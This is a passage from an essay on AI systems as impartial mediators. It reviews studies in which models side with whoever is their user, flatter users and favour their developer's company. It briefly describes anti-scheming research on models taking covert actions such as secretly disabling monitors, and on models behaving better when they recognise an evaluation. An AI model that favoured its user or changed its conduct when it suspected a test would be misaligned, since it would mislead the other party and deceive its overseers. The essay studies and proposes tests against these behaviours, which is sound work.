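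A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, formalises the idea. Each player has a "fair set", which contains every outcome in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The procedure considers only outcomes that are in everyone's fair set and picks a best one, meaning that no other outcome among them would make one player better off without making another worse off. Whatever the others do, each player must have some response that they would consider fair to themselves, and the range of these responses can't change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the fair sets overlap and that a best outcome exists.

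In one example, two players could get 1 point each by cooperating fully, but each thinks the fair result is 1.1 for themselves and 0.8 for the other. For every point a player falls short of 1.1, they insist that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives them about 0.77 each, so they lose almost a quarter of what they could have had because of a slight disagreement about what is fair.

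The same 10 percent penalty would give Ana $3,667 and Ben $2,667, and waste the other $3,667. If Ana then raised her claim by $200, she would lose $22 and Ben would lose $222. Exaggeration therefore no longer pays, and hurting the other side out of spite now costs a little money. Both are still certain to do better than at an impasse.

*Cooperative Oracles* is about computer programs that can predict one another's choices. People can't do that, but a mediator could achieve something similar by asking Ana and Ben privately which splits each would accept and announcing only the result. The mediator would also have to persuade them to leave $3,667 unclaimed, and a single pair has no good reason to do this once both have stated their claims. Later users would benefit by learning that the mediator doesn't reward exaggeration, but Ana and Ben would lose the money even though their claims may have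 been sincere.

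## Whether an AI favours the person it is talking to

A mediator that asks Ana and Ben in private what each would accept has to treat their answers alike, and so does one that follows any of the four approaches. A facilitator that favoured Ana could present her proposals first and test Ben's harder. A mediator correcting their judgement could find two weaknesses in her claim and six in his. One using a formula would only have to believe her when she overstated her fallback and catch him when he overstated his. One judging the merits could prefer hours to introductions because Ana was the one who asked.

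The assistant could favour Ana even if nobody deliberately biased it, because she opened it, described the dispute to it and will decide whether to use it again, while Ben may never see the conversation.

### How training for approval could create a side

Developers train language models partly by having people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people pick. When the message is about a quarrel, the person choosing is often one of the people in it. Ana could pick the answer that says she deserves $7,000 without anyone asking Ben which answer he prefers.

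Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this pressure in three large collections of such choices. Overall, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often in cases where the user was right. But when the user had made a mistaken claim about morals or other people, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers. The margin was 3 points among paid crowdworkers, and in the third collection, from annotators in five countries, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

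So training an AI on people's approval doesn't always make it flatter them. But when users vote on their own conversations, they do seem to reward flattery in the kind of conversation people have about a dispute.

Developers can also have another AI model grade the answers, but this has a similar problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". That would be a serious fault in a mediator, though its developer might well ask for social harmony. After training on 20 such sets of instructions, a small Llama model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9 percent of test cases on average, compared with 36.9 percent after training on instructions that favoured the opposite values. The effect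 is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it.

### Sixty disputes with the labels switched

It is hard to tell from an ordinary conversation whether a model sides with Ana because she is the user or because she has the better case. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) separated these explanations. They prepared 60 disputes over things like an overhanging tree, a loan, an inheritance and child custody. Each dispute had two paragraphs describing the same facts, one from each party's point of view.

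Each prompt contained both paragraphs, one labelled "my side of the story" and the other "their side of the story". The model had to answer in one word whether it sided with "You" or "Them". Switching the labels and the order of the paragraphs gave four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts in all. A model that judged only the contents would favour the same party in all four versions.

Christian and Mazor measured the bias in logits, the scores from which a model calculates how likely each next word is. If "You" and "Them" have equal scores, the model is equally likely to give either answer. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a two-point difference makes the higher-scoring answer about seven times as likely as the other, and a five-point difference makes it about 150 times as likely.

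When a party became the user, support for that party rose by an average of 9.34 logits in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 16.10 in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. In a dispute that GPT-4.1 would otherwise find evenly balanced, a shift of 9.34 means odds of more than 100 to 1 in favour of the user. If Ana and Ben each submitted the same two accounts, each would be told they were right.

Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but was biased against them in a minority of disputes. Christian and Mazor point out that unfairness to one user doesn't make up for favouring another. The averages don't show how often a verdict changed, because a model can go from 99 percent to 99.99 percent certain, a shift of 4.6 logits, and still give the same answer.

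The researchers also tried asking the AI to be fair. The figures below are average shifts towards the user, in logits, so a negative one means a bias against the user.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.34 | 16.10 |
| Ignore who the user is, or imagine not knowing | 2.5 to 6.6 | More than 11 |
| Don't be sycophantic | −5.94 | More than 11 |

Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic turned it against the user. An instruction like this gives the model a direction but no way to tell when it has gone far enough. The law students who read a reminder to be neutral had a similar difficulty, except that they corrected too little. In a parallel test on decisions such as loans and promotions, Christian and Mazor told the models to answer as if they didn't know a person's race and gender. This moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave when they really didn't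 know.

A model can get an opinion from a copy of itself that hasn't been told which side the user is on, whereas people can't forget which side they are on. Christian and Mazor gave the dispute to a fresh copy, with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and then showed the copy's answer to the model that had been told who the user was. This reduced the bias more than any of the instructions did.

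Some bias remained, because the models followed the copy selectively. GPT-4.1 followed it 83 percent of the time when the copy's answer favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 percent. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that a model already leaning towards the user more readily accepts a second opinion that agrees with it. People do this too, without realising they are biased.

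A mediator can avoid the problem by using the blind copy's answer directly, since the copy can't favour a user it can't identify. But the blinding has to be thorough. Notes that an assistant wrote after an hour with Ana would probably contain many clues that she was its user. When the researchers let the models decide whether to consult a blind copy, the models rarely did so in the disputes, and when they did, they often gave the copy too little information.

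Both models are old and had to answer in a single word, so the results are a poor guide to how much current assistants favour their users. The method would still work on any model.

### Newer models

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four more recent models: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and each time readers had decided the poster was not. Each conflict also had a second version, told by the other person. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues.

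Each model saw one version of a conflict at a time and had to say whether the narrator was in the wrong. Klem and Peters counted how often it cleared both narrators. DeepSeek's model did so in 82.3 percent of conflicts through the interface meant for programmers, but in 43 percent through the public app. ChatGPT cleared both narrators more often in its app, by 24.2 percentage points. The study can't show why the results differed, though developers do add their own instructions to their apps. Anyone choosing a model for a mediation service should therefore test the finished service, because the same model could give very different results elsewhere.

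These rates probably overstate the bias. Each narrator chooses what to mention, so the model had different information each time, whereas Christian and Mazor's models always had both accounts. Sometimes neither person has done much wrong, and the model had only two verdicts to choose from. Klem and Peters also ran three of the four models with little or no extended reasoning. Even so, they chose conflicts in which the second narrator was supposed to be at fault, so a model that clears both narrators most of the time is not much use as a judge.

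A mediator that favours whoever it is talking to would side with Ana in her private session and with Ben in his. Someone who checked only whether it treated them equally would find nothing wrong, but Ana and Ben would each leave more confident in their own side than when they arrived.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested something closer to a private session. They asked seven models to comment on 200 posts from the same forum, presented as a stranger's behaviour, then sent the models the same posts as if the user had written them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld criticism from the user in 27.7 percent of the cases where it had criticised the stranger, GPT-5 in 40.6 percent and Llama 3.3 in 46.3 percent. The models rarely criticised the user when they had not criticised the stranger. Part of the gap may be because only the first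 version included an explicit request to comment on the person's actions.

For most of the models, the gap grew when they had information about the user's mood, especially loneliness or distress. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it grew by 17 to 25 percentage points. People in a dispute are often upset, so a model may be least likely to raise the weak points in their case during a private session, which is where a mediator most needs to raise them.

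An assistant may also know one party much better than the other. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models a stored profile of each person. Overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly with GPT-5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before a question. Unwarranted agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus.

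Some recent models seem to resist favouring the person they are talking to quite well. But if Ana invites Ben into a mediation run by an assistant she has used for a year, the assistant will have a profile of her and not of him. It would be sensible to start the mediation without a profile of either person.

### What flattering advice does to the person who receives it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied AI models' bias towards their users and its effects. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' conduct 49 percent more often than people did. In 2,000 conflicts where Reddit readers had blamed the person who posted, the models sided with that person 51 percent of the time on average.

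They then ran three experiments to see how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI in a live chat. In each experiment, half the participants got replies that endorsed their conduct and half got replies that criticised it. The table compares the first group with the second.

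| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship included apologising and changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent of those who had read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. One reason may be that the flattering advice mentioned the other person less often.

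Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted them more and were more willing to come back for advice. Many called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair". Those who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected, which is a problem for anything that calls itself a neutral mediator. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

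These experiments compared an AI that took the user's side with one that took the other side. Some participants in the live chats were presumably right about their own conflict, in which case the misleading advice came from the critical AI. The experiments had no neutral adviser, so the results don't show whether flattery makes people less willing to apologise than they would otherwise be.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, casts some doubt on this. It used a neutral AI for comparison. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. Much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the criticism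 rather than the flattery. If so, an assistant that only stopped flattering Ana might not make her more willing to compromise.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find effects over a longer period. In their three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who regularly discussed personal matters with a flattering AI became slightly less satisfied with their real social life than those who talked to a neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). When 500 other people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

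Neutrality can also be hard to convey. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. If a facilitator summarises Ana's account back to her, she may think it accepts the account as true. It should probably tell her plainly that summarising her account doesn't mean accepting it, and that it is about to summarise Ben's account for him too.

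### When each party has already asked an AI

Many people will have had advice from an AI before they reach a mediator. Robert (2026) reports in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* that more clients now ask AI for legal guidance before they start working with a lawyer. Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, cites a 2026 survey by the legal software company Clio in which nearly one in four American adults had asked AI a legal question, and 46 percent said they would ask it before contacting a lawyer.

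Some lawyers think this makes cases harder to settle. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026), they complain that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces wrong or irrelevant case law, and leads clients to second-guess them. These are only impressions, and lawyers have reason to dislike being second-guessed. Clients and lawyers were also overoptimistic long before chatbots, so we cannot tell how much AI has added without figures for similar cases in which nobody used it.

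The complaint is plausible, though, and flattery is only part of the reason. Davies, a lawyer, points out that even an accurate answer can mislead if the chatbot lacks a fact the user never thought to mention. He imagines a business owner who asks whether a late delivery lets her cancel a contract. The chatbot finds the right clause, but a lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she heard about the delay. Similarly, Ana can't tell her assistant about Ben's three weeks of lunches if she doesn't know about them, so even an impartial model would give her an answer that was too favourable.

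Suppose Ana and Ben each talk to their own assistant, and each then wants $500 more. Their combined claims now exceed the fee by $4,000 instead of $3,000. Each also has what looks like an independent opinion supporting the higher figure, though both opinions may come from the same model.

A mediator could ask each person what they told their assistant and what they left out. If both agree, it could combine the two accounts, remove the names and show both people the answer that results. This would correct for missing facts as well as flattery, and neither person would have to admit asking a bad question.

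Private advice doesn't have to push people apart, because an assistant could ask Ana to list the weaknesses in her case. But people don't usually ask for that kind of advice, and the AI that prepared students for a negotiation affirmed them far more often than human mediators did.

### Who spoke first, who writes better and who made the model

A mediator that can't tell who its user is could still be partial in other ways, most simply through the order in which it reads the accounts. If Ana started the conversation, her account comes first, and a model might give more weight to the first account, or to the last. Christian and Mazor presented every dispute in both orders and averaged the results, so order can't explain the bias they found. They left the separate effect of order for later research, but order sometimes changed models' answers to Hosseini and Khanna's division problems. A mediator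 can deal with this by judging the case in both orders and, if the verdict changes, treating the case as too close to call.

Good writing is harder to allow for, because clear accounts often contain better arguments. A model may also favour writing that resembles its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) cites several studies in which models rated their own writing or judgements above those of other models. Some of the higher ratings may reflect real quality, but some bias remained after researchers allowed for quality. These studies weren't about disputes. Still, if Ana polishes her statement with the same model the mediator runs on and Ben types his on his phone, she may gain an advantage that has nothing to do with the job. Before assessing the statements, the mediator could rewrite both in the same plain style and let each party correct the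 new version of their own.

The last problem arises when the company that made the model has an interest in the dispute. Lehr and colleagues asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of rival models. In OpenAI's web interface, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini for 98 percent of the words. The preference disappeared when they used the API, where GPT-4o apparently had no information about which model it was. It came back when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and when they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini. GPT-4o also preferred whichever company, OpenAI or Google, made the model it had been told it was.

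The preference also affected practical judgements. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job applicants who had praised one model and dismissed another, and products that ran on one or the other. Their ratings favoured the option linked to their supposed identity 65.6 percent of the time, and 64.9 percent of the time when they were told to be neutral and unbiased. The differences in ratings were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but could be enough to decide a close case.

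This evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 models choosing between technology companies, so it may not apply to a customer's complaint against one. If Ana had a billing dispute with OpenAI, she would still have good reason to object to ChatGPT as the mediator. A Google model might also be biased, against OpenAI as a rival, and would have its own leanings about who has to prove what. Replacing OpenAI's name with "Company D" would help with the bias against a rival, unless the details of the bill identified the company.

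## How impartial behaviour can be trained and tested

A mediation service can hide the parties' names and combine their accounts whatever model it uses. A developer can also train the model itself to treat the parties alike. The developer first has to decide what the model should do for each of two people who want opposite things, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules only partly cover this.

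### What the developers' rules cover

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes Claude's principals, those whose instructions Claude should take into account and on whose behalf it acts, from anyone else in the conversation. Anthropic, the operators who build services with Claude, and users are all principals. If Claude negotiates for one person, it should be honest and considerate to the other party but should not represent that party's interests.

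How Claude should treat Ben therefore depends on how he comes into the conversation. If Ana asks Claude to help her write to him, he isn't a principal, and Claude should help her get a good deal without deceiving him. If they both sign in to the same mediation, both are principals and Claude should act for both, but it's unclear how to do that when every dollar for one comes from the other. It's also unclear what Claude owes Ben if Ana pastes in his messages and asks what would be fair, because she is the only user but has asked for a fair answer, not for help in winning.

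OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) instead ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the app, then the user's. If two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This works well when one person changes her mind, but with two users, a literal reading would favour whoever typed last. If Ana told the assistant to divide the fee by hours, Ben could cancel that by telling it not to.

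The Model Spec also asks the assistant to consider the purpose of an instruction and the likely goals of the people involved, including third parties. A sensible model should therefore treat Ben as opposing Ana's instruction rather than correcting it, but it would still need another basis for choosing between them. On moral questions, the default is to explain the main views without taking a side, much as a facilitative mediator would. Users can change that default. If Ana asked for the best case for $7,000, the assistant should generally write it.

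OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes they describe mostly concern teenagers and, in August, false or unsupported premises, rather than users with opposed interests. People can already bring their disagreements to ChatGPT together in group chats of up to 20 people, and FutureCIO's *OpenAI rolls out group chats in ChatGPT* lists settling debates among the uses of these chats.

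Both companies let the business that runs a service give instructions its users can't override. A mediation service could use this to give both parties equal standing and stop either from changing the rules alone. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they see a case for firm rules where flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. A mediator's response to inflated claims seems a good candidate for a firm rule.

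Writing the rule down doesn't ensure that the model can follow it. GPT-4.1 began siding against its users when researchers told it not to be sycophantic, so a developer may have to change the model itself, not just its instructions.

### Training on swapped pairs

The most direct method is to show a model the same dispute twice, once with Ana as the user and once with Ben, and penalise it if its verdict changes. Let *J* be the fraction of the fee that the model awards to Ana. The condition is:

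*J*(Ana asks) = *J*(Ben asks)

The developer then adds a penalty to the model's other training goals:

penalty = *λ* × [*J*(Ana asks) − *J*(Ben asks)]²

The number *λ* sets how much consistency matters compared with those other goals. If the model gives Ana $6,500 when she asks and $5,000 when Ben does, the difference is 0.15 of the fee and the penalty is 0.0225*λ*. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total over many disputes.

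A model can bring this penalty to zero by awarding each side half in every dispute. Askell and colleagues warn that training even a narrow behaviour can change a model's general understanding of what it is. For example, penalising a model whenever its verdict changes could unintentionally teach it that it is the kind of assistant that avoids verdicts.

A better penalty compares both answers with the one the model gives when it doesn't know who the user is:

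penalty = *λ* × {[*J*(Ana asks) − *J*(blind)]² + [*J*(Ben asks) − *J*(blind)]²}

Suppose the blind answer gives Ana $5,700. The model that varies between $6,500 and $5,000 now has a penalty of 0.0113*λ*, and one that always awards $5,000 has a penalty of 0.0098*λ*, so always awarding half no longer avoids the penalty. The blind answer has to come from a fixed copy of the model, because training could otherwise move it towards half along with the other two answers.

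Christian and Mazor's test on loans and promotions gives a good reason to prefer this version. They wrote 65 scenarios, each in eight variants that differed only in the person's race and gender, and compared the answers with the answer to a blind variant that mentioned neither. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer, in logits.

| What the researchers asked | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
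|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

With the redacted copy, neither model showed a detectable average preference for any race or gender. But GPT-4.1's answers were nearly twice as far from its blind ones as before, which someone comparing only group averages would have missed. A mediator could likewise treat Ana and Ben alike on average and still give both worse judgements than it would give two strangers.

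Some of that distance may come from the wording, since the blind versions also replaced "he" and "she" with "they". The experiment changed only the prompts, so it can't show what training on pairs would do, and nobody in it was in a dispute.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Researchers have tested consistency training in experiments. The developer asks the model a question without any distracting cue and records its answer, then adds a cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway. Because the training target is the model's own earlier answer, nobody has to decide which answer is right.

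Chua and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). Training against one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86 percent on new tasks, and from kinds of cue not included in the training by an average of 37 percent. A mediator trained to ignore who is asking might therefore still respond to who spoke first or who writes better, so a developer should probably include all of these in training.

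*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, by Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), reports the best recent experiment. They compared the method with a variant that trains the model's internal activity, and not just its answer, to be the same with and without the cue. Both reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy by about the same amount. Training on answers worked better against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). It cut jailbreaks' success rate from 67.8 to 2.9 percent on one set of harmful requests.

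These were requests that the model should refuse and questions with known answers, rather than disputes, but the method would carry over easily. The service would record a verdict on the dispute between "Person D" and "Person Q", then add Ana's name, profile and distress, and train the model to give the same verdict.

Two problems would remain. A model that copies its own blind answers also copies their faults, so if it undervalues introductions when it doesn't know who is asking, it will go on doing so. Somebody also has to decide which details are irrelevant. Ana's distress shouldn't change her share of the fee, but it should probably change how the mediator talks to her. People disagree about whether her unpaid rent should change her share, and developers who trained the model to ignore it would be settling that question without telling anyone.

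### Ratings from both parties or from outsiders

A developer who trains on people's ratings could collect them from both Ana and Ben. Suppose Ana rates one answer nine out of ten and Ben rates it two, while both rate a second answer six. Training on Ana's ratings alone favours the first answer. Averaging both people's ratings slightly favours the second (6 against 5.5), and using only the lower rating for each answer strongly favours it (6 against 2).

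Scoring an answer by the lower of the two parties' ratings protects each party from an answer that only the other likes, but it also gives the harsher judge more influence. If Ana rates anything below $7,000 a two and Ben is more generous, the model can improve its score only by pleasing Ana. Her self-serving bias then influences the model through her ratings instead of her claims.

The best-known attempt to train an AI on the judgement of everyone affected used their votes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues had people play an investment game in groups of four. One player usually started with more money than the others. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund, the fund grew, and a rule determined how it was divided among them. Players tried two rules and voted for the one they preferred.

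The researchers built simulated players that invested and voted like the real ones, and trained an AI to find a rule that would win their votes. When new people played, a majority preferred the AI's rule to several standard ones, including equal shares and payment in proportion to the amount invested. The AI's rule mostly paid people according to the share of their funds they invested, and paid very little to those who invested less than about half.

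The result is striking because nobody had told the AI that effort should count relative to means. But it shows that an AI can find a rule that most members of a group like, and a vote between Ana and Ben would end one to one. The method would be more useful for choosing a service's general rules, where many people can vote before they know which side of a dispute they will be on.

Uninvolved raters have no stake in the dispute, and in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison, paid crowdworkers rewarded flattery less than users did. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) report in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that outsiders can also notice sycophancy when there is no agreed right answer. Across three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and a user and rated the chatbot's behaviour.

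Rehani and colleagues started with 30 statements and kept eight, in three groups. The groups covered uncritical agreement (such as whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions), eagerness to please, and excitement. Chatbots told to flatter scored higher in all three groups than chatbots told to challenge the user. AI raters could also tell the two kinds apart, which would make it affordable to check every session.

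These conversations involved one user and no opposing party. A chatbot that supports a user who is right still gets a higher sycophancy score, because readers rate how much it agreed, not whether it should have. A mediation service could partly correct for this by having outsiders score both private sessions. If the AI questioned Ben's assumptions throughout and never questioned Ana's, the two scores would differ, and someone could then check whether Ben's account justified the extra questioning.

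Readers also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. Training a mediator to score low on sycophancy might therefore make it colder, which would be a loss if people accept settlements partly because they feel heard.

Cutting flattery doesn't necessarily make a verdict fairer either. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, recorded a model's internal activity when it praised the user and when it didn't, and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference as the model answered made it praise people more, but hardly changed how often it agreed with their mistakes. They found a separate pattern for wrongly agreeing, which had little effect on praise. The same held in three models from two developers.

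The questions were simple arithmetic and facts, and the researchers used only those the model could answer correctly without pressure. It isn't clear that the separation would be as clean for a judgement about what an introduction is worth. Still, the finding is a reason to measure flattery and favouritism separately, and to be wary of a developer who claims to have reduced one when they have only reduced the other.

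### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave and have it apply that guidance to its own answers. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the principles in Anthropic's constitution to criticise and revise its responses during training. Azar (2026) reports that the company also uses the document to create training data and rank responses.

For a mediator, the principle might be "Raise a doubt about one party's claim only if you would raise it about the other's." Suppose the model drafts a reply to Ben that calls his three weeks of lunches unverified. It then checks the draft against the principle, finds that it never asked Ana for her timesheet, and either rewrites the reply or asks her too. Training on many such revisions should improve the model's first drafts. The principle needs careful wording, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' instructions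 for social harmony showed.

There is good evidence that written principles can change a model's behaviour, though it comes from work on a different problem. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking restrictions. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. It is less certain that a rule against favouritism would work as well. A model that secretly disables a monitor can usually tell that it is breaking a rule, but a mediator that finds one side's account slightly more convincing may see no sign of favouritism in its own reasoning.

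*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules. These tests are useful where the rules are clear. But when the rules don't settle which of two users should prevail, a model can favour either one without breaking the rules, so a mediation service needs its own tests.

### Four tests for a mediator

A service can test a finished mediator by giving it versions of a dispute that differ in one respect and comparing the results. The service doesn't need to know how the developer trained the mediator.

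In a role-swap test, the facts stay the same and the other party becomes the user. The tester can also swap the names or the order of the accounts. The score should include both the average size of the change and the average change in the user's favour. If people got $1,000 more as the user in half the disputes and $1,000 less in the other half, the average advantage would be zero even though every verdict had changed. Running each version several times also helps, because a $300 change after a swap is little evidence of bias if identical runs differ by $300.

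A fact test changes a fact that should affect the verdict. The tester could raise Ana's share of the 100 hours from 60 to 90, or add the email in which she and Ben agreed to divide the fee by hours. People may disagree about how much the verdict should move but agree about the direction, so the simplest score is the percentage of tests in which the verdict moves in the right direction. If the parties have agreed on a rule, the tester can also check whether the verdict moves by the right amount.

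In a claim test, Ana asks for more without giving a new reason. The score is the change in her share divided by the change in her claim. The ideal score is zero, and a mediator that splits the difference scores 0.5. The tester should also try unsupported statements about fallbacks, since a mediator that uses the Nash solution rewards those instead of larger claims.

Finally, a version test runs old disputes through a new version of the model. It measures the percentage of verdicts that change, compared with the percentage that change when the old version is given the same cases twice. It also checks whether the changes favour one kind of party, as they did between the two versions of Claude that were given the Lemon complaints. A change can be an improvement, so a poor result doesn't prove that the new version is worse, but a service should look at the cases before it updates.

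No single test is enough. The table shows how Ana's share would change under five simple mediators, assuming nothing else in the dispute changes.

| Mediator | Ana becomes the user instead of Ben | Her hours rise from 60 to 90 | Her claim rises by $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always awards half | No change | No change | No change |
| Splits the difference between claims | No change | No change | +$500 |
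| Splits the surplus over fallbacks | No change | No change | No change |
| Divides by hours | No change | +$3,000 | No change |
| Divides by hours, plus $500 for the user | +$1,000 | +$3,000 | No change |

The mediator that always awards half passes the role-swap and claim tests perfectly, and would pass the version test too, but it fails the fact test because it ignores the facts of the dispute. The mediator that splits the difference passes the role-swap test but rewards exaggeration. The mediator that favours its user fails the role-swap test but passes the other two tests in the table. A service should publish each score separately, because an average would let it advertise 75 percent for a mediator that always awards half.

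Dividing by hours passes every test in the table, but it gives Ben nothing for finding the client. A second fact test, in which Ana found the client instead, would reveal this because the verdict would stay the same. But someone who believes that finding a client shouldn't count would say that the verdict should stay the same. The tester therefore needs some view of what is fair to choose which facts to change.

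Facilitators don't give verdicts, so testers have to examine the conversation. They could compare the first package the AI proposes when Ana opens the session with the one it proposes when Ben does, and count the weaknesses it raises in each private session. This would also expose a mediator that sides with whoever it is talking to, which a test of the final settlement could miss.

### What the tests can miss

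All four tests measure how a verdict changes, so a mediator can pass them while being consistently wrong. For example, a mediator might start from an equal split and add $100 to Ana's share for each hour she worked over 50. It would ignore her claim and respond to her hours in the right direction. It would give her $6,000 for 60 hours, which looks sensible, and $9,000 for 90, but it would also give her $5,000 for only ten.

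More fact tests would catch that mistake, but not a consistent preference for one reasonable standard over another. To detect such a preference, a service could ask a varied group of uninvolved people to judge the same disputes, and publish how much their judgments differ. If most of them would give Ana between $4,800 and $6,000, an AI verdict of $5,900 isn't an error. But if the AI chooses a figure near the top of the range in every such dispute, people who find clients should know that before they agree to use it.

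A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Schoen and colleagues found that the models they tested often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and that this awareness reduced covert actions. Two paragraphs of equal length about an overhanging tree look like a test, especially to a model whose training included thousands of similar ones. Real disputes with the identifying details removed would be harder to recognise as tests. A service could also rerun a sample of its past cases with the parties swapped, if the parties consent, and check whether the results match the published scores.

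Simulated parties are convenient for testing whole conversations, but they have no stake in the outcome. An AI playing Ana can insist on $7,000 because it was instructed to, and it can drop the demand when the mediator makes a good argument. The real Ana worked the 60 hours, and she may stop listening after one clumsy remark, or accept the settlement and then break her promise about the next client.

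### What a field trial should measure

Researchers could randomly assign real disputes to an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. They should include every assigned dispute in the results, even if a party refuses to take part or leaves halfway. If people the mediator treated badly tend to leave, the remaining settlements will make the service look fairer than it is.

They could also randomly choose which party opens the session and gives its account first. Because the order is random, any average advantage for the first party would have to come from the procedure or the AI. If shares typically vary by 15 percentage points between similar disputes, reliably detecting a three-point advantage would take about 400 disputes for each order.

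The settlement rate alone would reveal little about impartiality, because a mediator can raise it by pressing whoever gives way more easily. Researchers would have to record what each party received compared with their fallback, and have outsiders judge a sample of cases without knowing who opened the session or what the settlement was. They should also ask each party separately how fair the process seemed, ideally once before the result and again some months later, since people think better of a process that has just produced a deal. When they ask again, they could also check whether Ben had paid and whether Ana had offered him the next job.

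Exaggeration would take longer to measure, because the first users won't know how the mediator responds to a high claim. But they will tell their friends what happened, and companies that use the mediator often will keep records. The researchers could track the opening claims in similar disputes for a year or more. If the claims kept rising, people would probably have found a way of exaggerating that gets them better settlements, even if the mediator had passed the claim test before the trial began.
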